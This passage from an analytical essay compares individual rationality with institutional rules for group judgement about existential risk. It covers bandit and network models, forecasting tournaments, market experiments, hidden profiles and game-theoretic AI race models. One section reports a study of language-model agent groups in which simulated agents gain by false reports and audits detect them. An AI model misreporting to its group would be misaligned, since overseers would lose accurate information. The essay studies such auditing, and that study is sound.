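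When she works alone, k is 1. Her chances of trying the other treatment are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up without limit, so she will keep coming back to both treatments and early bad luck will not mislead her for ever. When two such doctors share results, k is 2, and the chances become 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than one. Suppose that after ten rounds the better treatment has failed every time they tried it, while the worse one has sometimes worked. The chance that neither doctor ever tries the better one again is 83%, whereas either of them working alone would certainly have gone back to it.

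In the opposite case, each doctor has a favourite treatment. In round n, she uses her favourite with probability 1/n even if another has a better record, and otherwise picks whichever has done best so far. A doctor working alone starts with her favourite and never switches, because the treatments she has not tried have no recorded successes. But if every treatment is the favourite of at least one doctor in the network, everybody ends up using a best treatment. The doctor who favours the best treatment keeps testing it, her neighbours see the results and adopt it, and then their neighbours do the same.

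These theorems show what is possible, but it is harder to say how often real groups behave this way. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues argue that any more realistic model could also represent these methods, so the same split would reappear. That seems right, but it does not show that many scientists use such methods. The standards also have no deadline, so a group that finds the best treatment after a million rounds counts as a success. Success that slow is of little use against a danger that could end humanity in the meantime.

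Individual and group success are not completely independent either. If each member's method succeeds whatever her colleagues do, the group succeeds too. In this model, a doctor would have such a method if she kept trying the other treatment with probability 1/n, however many colleagues she had. The pair of doctors failed because each experimented less when she saw her colleague's results. A course could in principle teach them not to do this, but testing people one at a time would not reveal the problem.

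### Agreeing too soon

A group can also abandon a good option when every member interprets the evidence correctly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment test it, while the other two stay with the old one, whose success rate everyone already knows. The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests come out slightly against it.

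When the researchers pool their results, even the most hopeful researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls to 46%. All four go back to the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. With the probabilities in the example, this happens 16% of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her confidence would have been 56% and she would have run another test.

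Zollman then simulated larger communities, running each network 10,000 times. In one network, every researcher saw the results of just two neighbours, as if they sat in a ring. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. When he examined all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable but slower. Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect.

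Later work has narrowed the result considerably. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that the benefit of fewer connections does not hold up when the model's settings change. Zollman likewise says in his 2025 survey that keeping a variety of approaches matters for hard problems, where the options are similarly good or the results are noisy. When one treatment is far better, people will usually notice on their own. Laboratory groups searching for good solutions have sometimes done better with less information about each other's attempts, so the effect is not just an artefact of simulations. But restricting communication also delays agreement, and some ways of preserving disagreement tend to split a community into hostile camps.

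Advising virologists to share less would therefore be rash. A funder could instead pay one team to keep testing the approach that everybody else has abandoned. Funding is probably necessary because experimenting with an unpromising option is a public good. One team does the work and everyone learns from the result, so each team would rather leave it to another.

This advice is compatible with the cure for cascades, which was to share more, because the two groups failed for different reasons. The board already had all the readings it needed but lost them because members announced only their verdicts. Zollman's researchers still had to produce the evidence, and they stopped testing when they agreed. A group can publish every result and still assign someone to go on testing.

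This matters for choices that people can try repeatedly, such as vaccines or ways of containing a virus. It is much less useful for estimating how likely a virus is to kill everyone, because nobody can test that repeatedly.

### Dissenters who may be cooperating

People follow the crowd less than the theory of cascades predicts. In the standard experiment, the organisers choose one of two urns at random. In one urn two-thirds of the balls are black, and in the other two-thirds are white. One after another, participants draw a ball in private, put it back and publicly guess which urn it came from. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu, 2024) collects results from several versions. In one, when a participant's own ball favoured one urn and the total evidence favoured the other, 26% of guesses followed the ball. Only 4% of guesses went against both, so carelessness can't explain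 much of this. In another version, professional traders who had the chance to start a cascade trusted their own evidence 51% of the time, compared with 39% for students. The traders earned about as much as the students and fell into fewer wrong cascades.

A person who ignores the crowd gives up some accuracy but provides new evidence to everyone after her. On the usual account, these groups therefore benefit from their members' irrationality, which makes them a laboratory example of the second half of the independence thesis. Rich and Liu doubt this kind of explanation because it would be quite a coincidence for mere mistakes to help the group so regularly. They suggest that the people who ignore the crowd may be cooperating.

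To see how, they simulated ten people guessing in turn. If the third person reports her own ball instead of her best guess, her accuracy drops from 74% to 67%, while each of the last six people gains two or three percentage points. When everyone takes turns being third, they all do better if each person reports her own ball when she is third. But each would do better still by reporting her best guess in that position while the others reported their own balls. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

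Cooperation can make sense in such a situation if people expect to meet again and will stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't cooperate. With Rich and Liu's figures, this works if the chance of another round is at least 40%. They also suggest that some people may value a reputation for thinking independently, or belong to groups that reward it.

Traders, who face one another every working day, fit this explanation fairly well. Rich and Liu admit that their model leaves out a great deal. For one thing, people often can't tell who has let them down, because someone who agrees with the crowd may have drawn a ball of the crowd's colour. Zollman points out in his survey that experiments have not confirmed that dissenters act for the good of others. He also reports that people pay for private information more often than is worthwhile, which suggests the simpler explanation that they overrate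 their own evidence.

A similar dispute concerns ambition in science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit spread themselves across problems better than scientists who want the truth, because truth seekers all work on the most promising one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zollman later objected that people who want only the truth should be happy for anyone to find it, so they would spread out without wanting credit. Here too, a group that seems to benefit from its members' faults might do as well without them.

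Rich and Liu's objection does not affect the theorem about partisan doctors, which is a proof about what can happen. It does make traders and stubborn scientists weaker evidence that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. Rich and Liu accept the other half of the thesis and expect it to be common in practice, since there is no particular reason why choices that make sense for each person should add up to what is best for the group.

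That half matters more for deciding how to handle existential risk, because it means that a board of better reasoners may still get the answer wrong. Even if Rich and Liu are right about the dissenters, people would speak up only where they expected to meet again, or where the group noticed and rewarded them for it, and a board's rules affect both. If a board collects written readings before anyone speaks, its members do not need to be stubborn or generous, but they do need to have no reason to misreport what they found.

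## Experiments that change the people and the rules separately

A government that wanted better judgement from a safety board could train the members or change the rules they work under. To compare these remedies, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. The largest experiment of this kind began in September 2011, two and a half years after the dispute on LessWrong.

### Forecasts of real events

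IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for five university-based groups. Their forecasters estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years.

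The tournament used the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast added up over the possible outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, her score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, her score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.5 on a yes-or-no question by answering 50%.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive about 45 minutes of training or none. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team that shared news and argued on a website. The most effective training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers repeated the versions that had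 worked best. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks of a question:

| How forecasters worked | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| In a team of top forecasters | none yet | 0.19 |

In the second year, training reduced the error of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by 18%. Trained teams did 28% better than untrained people working alone. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through four years of tournaments and found that it consistently improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. This is better evidence for training than a bias test, because it concerns real events over many months.

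Team members were also taught to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's, so part of the apparent effect of teamwork may come from this teaching. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, but the effects of training and teamwork both remained when the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

People who saw the spread of other people's forecasts were more accurate than people who didn't, and team members were more accurate still. Perhaps they avoided an information cascade, which would have wasted some of what they knew, because they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and could revise them at any time.

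At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. Their error was about half that of untrained people working alone. They did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if luck had explained their first-year results. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy among the project's forecasters.

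However, nobody randomly assigned people to be superforecasters. They were capable, had capable colleagues, and worked much harder than ordinary teams, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. A board that chose its members by their forecasting record would also be using a rule to exploit differences in skill, so the result supports both the case for individual rationality and the case for better institutions.

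### Getting more from the same forecasts

The project also had to combine its forecasts into one. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule that worked best. It converts each probability to odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1, and takes the geometric mean of the odds (for three forecasts, the cube root of the three odds multiplied together). It then raises the result to a power that the researchers estimated from data. A power above 1 pushes the group's forecast towards 0% or 100%. The rule also gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people who have been accurate or diligent.

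Moving the average forecast further from 50% makes sense when people know different things. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces should say about 93%. If all three had got their evidence from the same article, 70% would be right.

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the algorithm for combining forecasts with a 35% improvement over a plain average. They attribute roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets, with teams and markets helping about equally. These figures can't be added together because their baselines differ. The recruitment figure compares the project with rival research programmes, while the algorithm figure compares two ways of combining forecasts.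 Still, the largest gain came from the algorithm, which did not make any forecaster more skilled.

The same arithmetic could badly mislead a board about extinction. Combining estimates of 1% and 6% by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 2.5%. Squaring the combined odds would reduce that to about 0.06%. Researchers could find a suitable power for geopolitical forecasts because hundreds of questions had resolved, but nobody has such a record for extinction.

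Even within the tournament, forecasters had trouble with rare events. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One bad result among 199 questions is no reason to reject the methods, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But good average performance is less reassuring when a single miss could kill everyone.

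### Markets full of random traders

A much bolder claim for rules over skill came out of a course on computer trading that the economist Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that his students wanted their programs to compete against one of his. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a trading strategy with one line of code.

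The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Six buyers each knew what a unit was worth to them, and six sellers each knew what it would cost them to supply. Gode and Sunder's program picked prices at random, between zero and the unit's value when it was buying and between the unit's cost and $200 when it was selling. It had no memory and did not try to maximise profits.

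Economists judge such a market by its efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a unit is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller $60, their trade creates a gain of $40, whatever price they agree on. The human traders and the random ones both had an efficiency of about 99%. Sunder and Gode were so sure this was a mistake that they spent months looking for bugs. They concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

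Critics have narrowed this conclusion considerably. Random traders who were allowed to trade at a loss did not achieve efficient results, so the ban on losses was crucial. Gode and Sunder described the ban as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no market could impose it, because the organisers would have to find out how much each buyer valued a unit and confiscate any money she had beyond that. The random traders were therefore individually rational in one respect, since they never accepted a trade that made them worse off. Sunder later also called this condition a form of individual rationality, though a very weak one.

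Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices varied about five times as much among random traders as among people. This is a serious limitation for collective truth-finding, because a prediction market is useful for its price. Random traders can allocate goods well while producing prices from which an onlooker learns very little. In a market about a dam, they would also have no knowledge to contribute.

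In an ordinary double auction, the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least tend to trade early and leave. The remaining traders have less room to disagree about the price, so even random bids drift towards the level where supply meets demand. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, removed this effect by immediately giving another trader each opportunity to buy or sell that had been used. Prices still settled near the predicted level when people traded, but not when bids were random, so the rules alone could not account for the result in that market.

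The details of the rules also mattered. Gode and Sunder's market erased every outstanding offer after each trade, so the random traders had to make new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) found in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* that average efficiency fell from 91% to 50% if offers stayed in place. Replacing only some of the offers was enough to keep efficiency high. Rules may need to serve a different purpose when traders are clever. In the simulations in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, restricting what clever traders could do made the market more efficient.

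### Facts that only one member holds

Traders in these auctions knew their own costs and values from the start. A safety board often has a harder task, because the facts it needs to decide may be scattered among its members. Suppose three members are choosing between two containment plans. All three know plan B's two advantages. Plan A has three equally important advantages, but each member knows a different one. Each member therefore arrives believing that B is ahead by two to one, although together they know enough to see that A is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

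*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of such groups. Members discussed facts that everyone already knew far more than facts that only one person had. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Because the experimenters decided who received which facts, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

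A change in procedure can improve a group's decisions. Groups in *Uncovering hidden profiles* made better decisions when someone had to play devil's advocate than when they discussed the problem freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the misleading facts are stronger.

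However, experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the answer after sharing all the relevant information, because people judge new facts in light of the choice they already prefer. This is close to the confirmation bias that the detective game taught players to resist. A board might therefore need both a rule that brings out the missing facts and members who can change their minds when they hear them.

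Hidden-profile experiments change who knows what, but they do not measure how much a group's way of working matters compared with its members' ability. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, tried to compare the two by pooling 22 studies of 1,356 groups. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, which the researchers attributed to a general "collective intelligence". How members worked together predicted this collective intelligence better than their individual skill did.

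Other psychologists dispute the measure. Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017) and argued that it did not support a single general ability. Bates and Gupta reported in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, though their three studies had only 312 participants. The larger sample of Riedl and colleagues partly answers both criticisms. But Riedl and colleagues observed how groups worked rather than assigning it, so they cannot easily rule out that able people organise themselves better. Their finding is therefore weaker evidence for changing the rules than an experiment that assigned them randomly would be.

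### Small models with good rules

Researchers can quickly give a human group new rules, but they cannot make its members several times more capable. With AI agents, they can change both. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) built groups out of language models, mainly comparing a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one that has 70 billion. Both are Meta models from 2024, so even the larger one is well behind the best models of 2026.

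In these experiments, an institution is a set of rules about who sees and reports what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record and how that record reaches the agent that decides. Han also tested broken versions of the rules, which kept the procedure but made its signal useless. If a broken rule had worked as well as a valid one, the benefit would have come from the extra steps rather than from what the rule was supposed to do.

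One task had twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, each ruling some answers out. No agent saw enough cards to solve it alone.

1. The rules gave each of four small models a different set of four cards.
2. Each model copied its clues into a standard form.
3. A check compared every copy with the card the model had actually seen.
4. The valid clues went into one table, and a final model used the table to choose an answer.

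Under these rules, the small models beat the much larger one by 58 percentage points, although the larger one drew on the same deck and made the same number of calls. Most of the result is explained by how many of the sixteen cards the small models saw between them, since even a model that reasons better cannot work out what is on a card it never receives. When three small models received two cards each, accuracy was 26%, because they never had enough clues between them to identify the answer. With four cards each, including repeats, it was 96%. When four models covered all sixteen cards, accuracy was 100%.

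The rules' advantage was even larger, 68 points, when several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting, repeated attempts and free debate all preserved the error, much as a majority vote does when every voter relies on the same faulty study. The successful rule required checking each claim against the original record. In a separate test with one false report, accuracy was 50 points higher with this kind of check than with one that only confirmed the report was in the right format.

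Han then simulated agents who could gain by making false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. That was 13.5 points better than making the agents more capable (0.65 instead of 0.55 on the simulation's scale) without audits. The result depended on checkability, the extent to which an outsider can find out whether a rule was broken or a report was false. When audits could not detect false reports, none of the four levels of punishment improved accuracy.

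The exact zero is unsurprising, since a simulated penalty that depends on detection has no effect when detection is impossible. The result illustrates why a severe penalty may fail to deter misreporting, but it cannot show how real people or AI systems would react to one. When Han used real language models as the reporters, they never misreported in 2,400 decisions, so there was no dishonesty for the audits to deter.

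Stronger models sometimes did not need the rules. Han tested three models on three tasks, including keeping a record up to date and deciding which expert to trust. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but they did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any task, apparently because it could do the same work directly from the raw information. These tasks did not include the two in which small models won by 58 and 68 points, so the result does not show that Claude could have solved the card puzzle without seeing all the cards.

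A similar pattern appeared with questions whose answers depended on several passages. A hand-written rule that followed names from one passage to another found more of the relevant evidence than a keyword search, and a trained model that ranked the passages found even more. The extra evidence the rule found did not clearly improve the answers, and accuracy was about seven points higher when the final model received the same passages in a plain ordered list.

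Han's paper is a single-author preprint that nobody appears to have replicated yet. Its most striking results come from artificial puzzles in which a program can check a claim against a card. The comparison with the three stronger models used only ten runs per test, and equal numbers of calls do not mean equal costs. Han also warns that the psychology behind the tasks is not evidence that AI agents think like people. The paper is much more useful for showing how a rule can fail than for predicting how large an effect a rule would have on a real board.

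### When a better reasoner can replace a rule

Better rules help most clearly when someone in the group knows a decisive fact but the person making the decision never hears it. If everyone knows the fact but misreads it, training or better recruitment is more promising. A board could tell which problem it has by collecting its members' evidence in writing before a meeting and comparing it with what they discuss. If the written evidence includes a decisive fact that never came up in the meeting, a more capable chair would probably not have solved the problem.

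A rule for organising evidence may add little when a capable reasoner already has all of it, as with Claude. Either remedy can also partly substitute for the other. In the second year of the forecasting tournament, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, but trained and untrained teams did equally well in the last week of a question. Members of a good team may learn from one another some of what a course would have taught them.

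These lessons are harder to apply to existential risk, because every experiment here had an answer that the researchers knew or would soon learn. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas nobody gets feedback on forecasts of extinction. An auditor also has no answer card that shows whether a particular virus would kill everyone.

An auditor can check smaller facts, such as whether a laboratory's filters passed inspection or whether it had an accident last year. Good rules could bring such facts to a board even if the overall estimate of the danger remains uncertain. Forecasters in the tournament earned status by being accurate, and Han's language models never lied for gain, but a laboratory that will lose a grant if it reports an accident has a reason to keep quiet. Even if the board hears about the accident, it may have a reason to let the experiment go ahead.

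## Why well-informed decision-makers still take the risk

A safety board that knows about the laboratory's accident and judges the danger correctly may still approve the experiment, because strangers would bear most of the harm. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction is in much the same position.

### What a state gets for its money

A lower risk of human extinction is a public good, because no country can stop the rest of the world from sharing it. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting new viruses would cost $1 billion and bring benefits worth $10 billion. A country that receives 5% of the benefits would pay $1 billion to gain $500 million, so it refuses to build the system, even though the world would gain a net $9 billion.

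A state acting alone and in its own interest will pay for a protective system only if its share of the total benefit exceeds the cost. If that share is 5%, the total benefit must be more than 20 times the cost. Officials who reject the system may have every figure right, so training in better judgement would not change their decision.

On this argument, states would spend too little rather than nothing. A state that received a quarter of the benefit would gain 2.5, so it would build the system alone and everybody else would use it free. The arithmetic also leaves out that governments and donors sometimes pay for things that mostly help strangers.

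The gap widens once future people are counted. Suppose the 10 counts only people alive today, and later generations would gain another 990. The state's calculation stays the same, because people who do not exist yet cannot pay taxes or vote. Even a world government that served everyone alive would refuse to spend 20 on a measure worth 1,000 in total, so cooperation between states would solve only part of the problem. Some philosophers deny that anyone loses if future people never exist, and they would put the extra benefit far below 990. Voters care about their grandchildren, but that concern probably fades well before the thirtieth generation.

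### Three ways of getting stuck

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) studied how societies fail at much more ordinary tasks. He uses the term "inadequate equilibrium" for a bad outcome that persists because nobody who could change it gains by doing so. He sorted the causes into three groups.

Sometimes the person who makes a decision does not benefit from getting it right. Yudkowsky concluded from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was badly damaging the country's economy by creating too little money. The bank's governors got no bonus when the economy grew. Investors who spotted the mistake could not profit from it either, since share prices already reflected it. Under new leadership the bank began creating far more money, and Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, then grew 2.3% in real terms. One country's recovery is weak evidence about monetary policy, but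 the governors had poor incentives whether or not he was right.

In other cases somebody knows the answer but cannot prove it to the person deciding. The owner of a sound used car worth $10,000 may get offers of only $8,000, because the owner of a bad car would also claim that it was sound. Yudkowsky thought something similar had happened with the formula that hospitals gave by drip to babies who could not digest food. The standard formula took its fat from soybean oil. In a comparison he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 4 of 42 on fish oil. People who knew this had no trustworthy way to make themselves heard above everyone else with an urgent cause.

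He put cognitive biases in this group too, and admitted that it took some sleight of hand. Someone who sees that an official is biased can point it out to her, but hundreds of other people are also trying to change her mind, and she cannot tell which of them to trust. That obstacle is real, but the classification is a little too convenient for anyone who wants to blame institutions, because a less biased official would not need to be told.

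The remaining cause is a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, a classified advertising website where buyers and sellers cannot rate each other. Everybody might prefer a rival site with ratings, but the first person to move there would find nobody to trade with.

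Any lasting failure is easy to explain in this way after the fact. For years Yudkowsky's favourite example was infections from tubes placed in large veins. These killed 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent at least half the infections. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had started adopting such precautions and infections had fallen by 43%, so the system he had thought was stuck was at least partly just slow to change.

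A virus laboratory could have all three problems at once. Its board would not bear most of the harm from an accident, an inspector could not tell an honest accident report from a doctored one, and a rival would run the experiment if this laboratory did not. Making the board liable for accidents would improve its incentives but would not stop the rival from running the experiment.

### Two races that look alike

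Picture two laboratories that can each hold back or race ahead with dangerous work. These are the payoffs to either of them:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in one game, 5 in the other | 2 |

In the game where racing alone yields 3, a laboratory that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is more than two-thirds. Two laboratories that are each 60% confident in the other will both race and get 2 each. If an honest conversation or an inspection raised their confidence to 70%, both would hold back and get 4 each. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

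If the payoff from racing alone is 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p and holding back is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Racing is worth more at every value of p. Even a laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back will race, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so whatever the laboratories believe about each other, they will race unless somebody changes the payoffs.

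A fine could make holding back the better choice. If any laboratory that races must pay 1.5, racing alone yields 3.5 and racing together yields 0.5, so a laboratory does better by holding back when its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The laboratories still need some trust, though less than in the first game. With a fine above 2, they need none. The deterrent effect depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 20 with a 5% chance of detection works like a fine of 1, which is too small to help, much as punishment failed in Han's simulations when audits could not detect false reports.

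The payoffs also depend on what people believe about the danger. A laboratory that finds out the virus is deadlier than it thought may lower the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, which changes its situation from a prisoner's dilemma to the other game. Better judgement can therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players have been underestimating the harm to themselves, but not if they already know about the harm and most of it falls on others.

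### How knowledge of rivals can raise the danger

More accurate beliefs can make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
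3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by about εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete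 safety.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if that is smaller. When e is 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

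In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. With µ at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

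In this model, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how close the race is, because teams that learn they are nearly tied take fewer safety precautions. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger and extra teams usually increase it, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging some of them.

Real AI developers watch each other for years and can change course, so a developer's openness may also reassure its rivals. The model leaves this out, because each team chooses its precautions once and cannot change them in response to what it sees. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the model that developers should keep their progress secret.

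### Which game AI developers are playing

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the real race. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper by legal scholars, calls it a prisoner's dilemma with no third party to enforce cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that universal acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium, even though leading developers recognise the danger. Part of its argument is that they fear falling behind more, because that looks certain and immediate, while a catastrophe looks only possible and further off.

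*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the race is a trust dilemma, because it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. It does this on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would both reduce the risks of not racing. The three works differ mainly in the numbers they put in the table, none of which were measured.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that which game states are playing depends on what their governments believe. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards an AI far more capable than any human. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and losing control of the AI is worth −C, a race that a state was sure to win would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C to it, which is negative when C exceeds about 5.7.

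When both states consider the cost very high, both pause. When they consider it low, both race, especially if they are level. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the state behind sprints to overtake it. The researchers argue that agreement is becoming more likely because people are more worried about AI, and they cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction. But public worry does not necessarily change a government's view. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such AI until it is safe. In their model, agreement is also easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" puts that advantage at its maximum.

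The players can also be firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. In the equilibria they mainly study, firms always race if this danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either. A firm that is ahead may then stop and wait until safety research or its rival catches up.

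Racing can remain the more profitable choice even when the risk is alarmingly high for everyone else. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they kept pace with safety research, and that the danger is the same however far ahead of that research they get. The formula then implies that racing is more profitable unless it brings a risk of disaster above 2% a year. At 1.9%, a decade of racing carries a 17% chance of disaster, yet two firms with accurate beliefs and complete trust in each other would still prefer it, because they count only their own lost profits, just as the state counted only its 5%.

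Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse because the teams in their model could not respond at all. Since AI developers choose again and again, the later model seems the better guide on this point, although it also omits a good deal, including third competitors and any way for the firms to speed up safety research.

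### What a bargain would need

A bad equilibrium leaves everyone with something to gain from a deal, so an economist might reply that rational actors who can see a better outcome will bargain their way to it. Twenty states that each get 5% of the benefit could split the cost of the virus system, each paying 0.05 for a benefit worth 0.5. Firms could sign a contract to slow down, or give an outsider the power to stop them.

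But a state that stays out of the deal still gets its benefit of 0.5 and avoids paying 0.05. The other nineteen could threaten to scrap the system unless everybody signs, but nobody would believe them, because each would be giving up 0.5 to avoid paying less than 0.003 more. And future generations, who may have the most at stake, cannot take part in the negotiations.

Two AI developers have an easier task, because each can punish the other by racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can keep both firms slow today without any contract. For this to work, each has to notice quickly when the other cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how quickly states would have to notice. Under its assumptions, which include a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, an agreement would be stable as long as a state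 that broke it had less than a 74% chance of winning the race. Checks built into AI chips might detect cheating early enough to keep that chance below 74%.

The New Indian Express contrasts a promise to limit missiles, which satellites can count, with a promise to limit how fast AI improves itself, which is much harder to check. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

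Firms would also need legal permission to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has therefore asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that rules of the kind he wants would protect established firms from newcomers. This is a serious difficulty because an agreement that made AI safer could have very similar terms to one that only made its developers richer.

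### What developers have said and done

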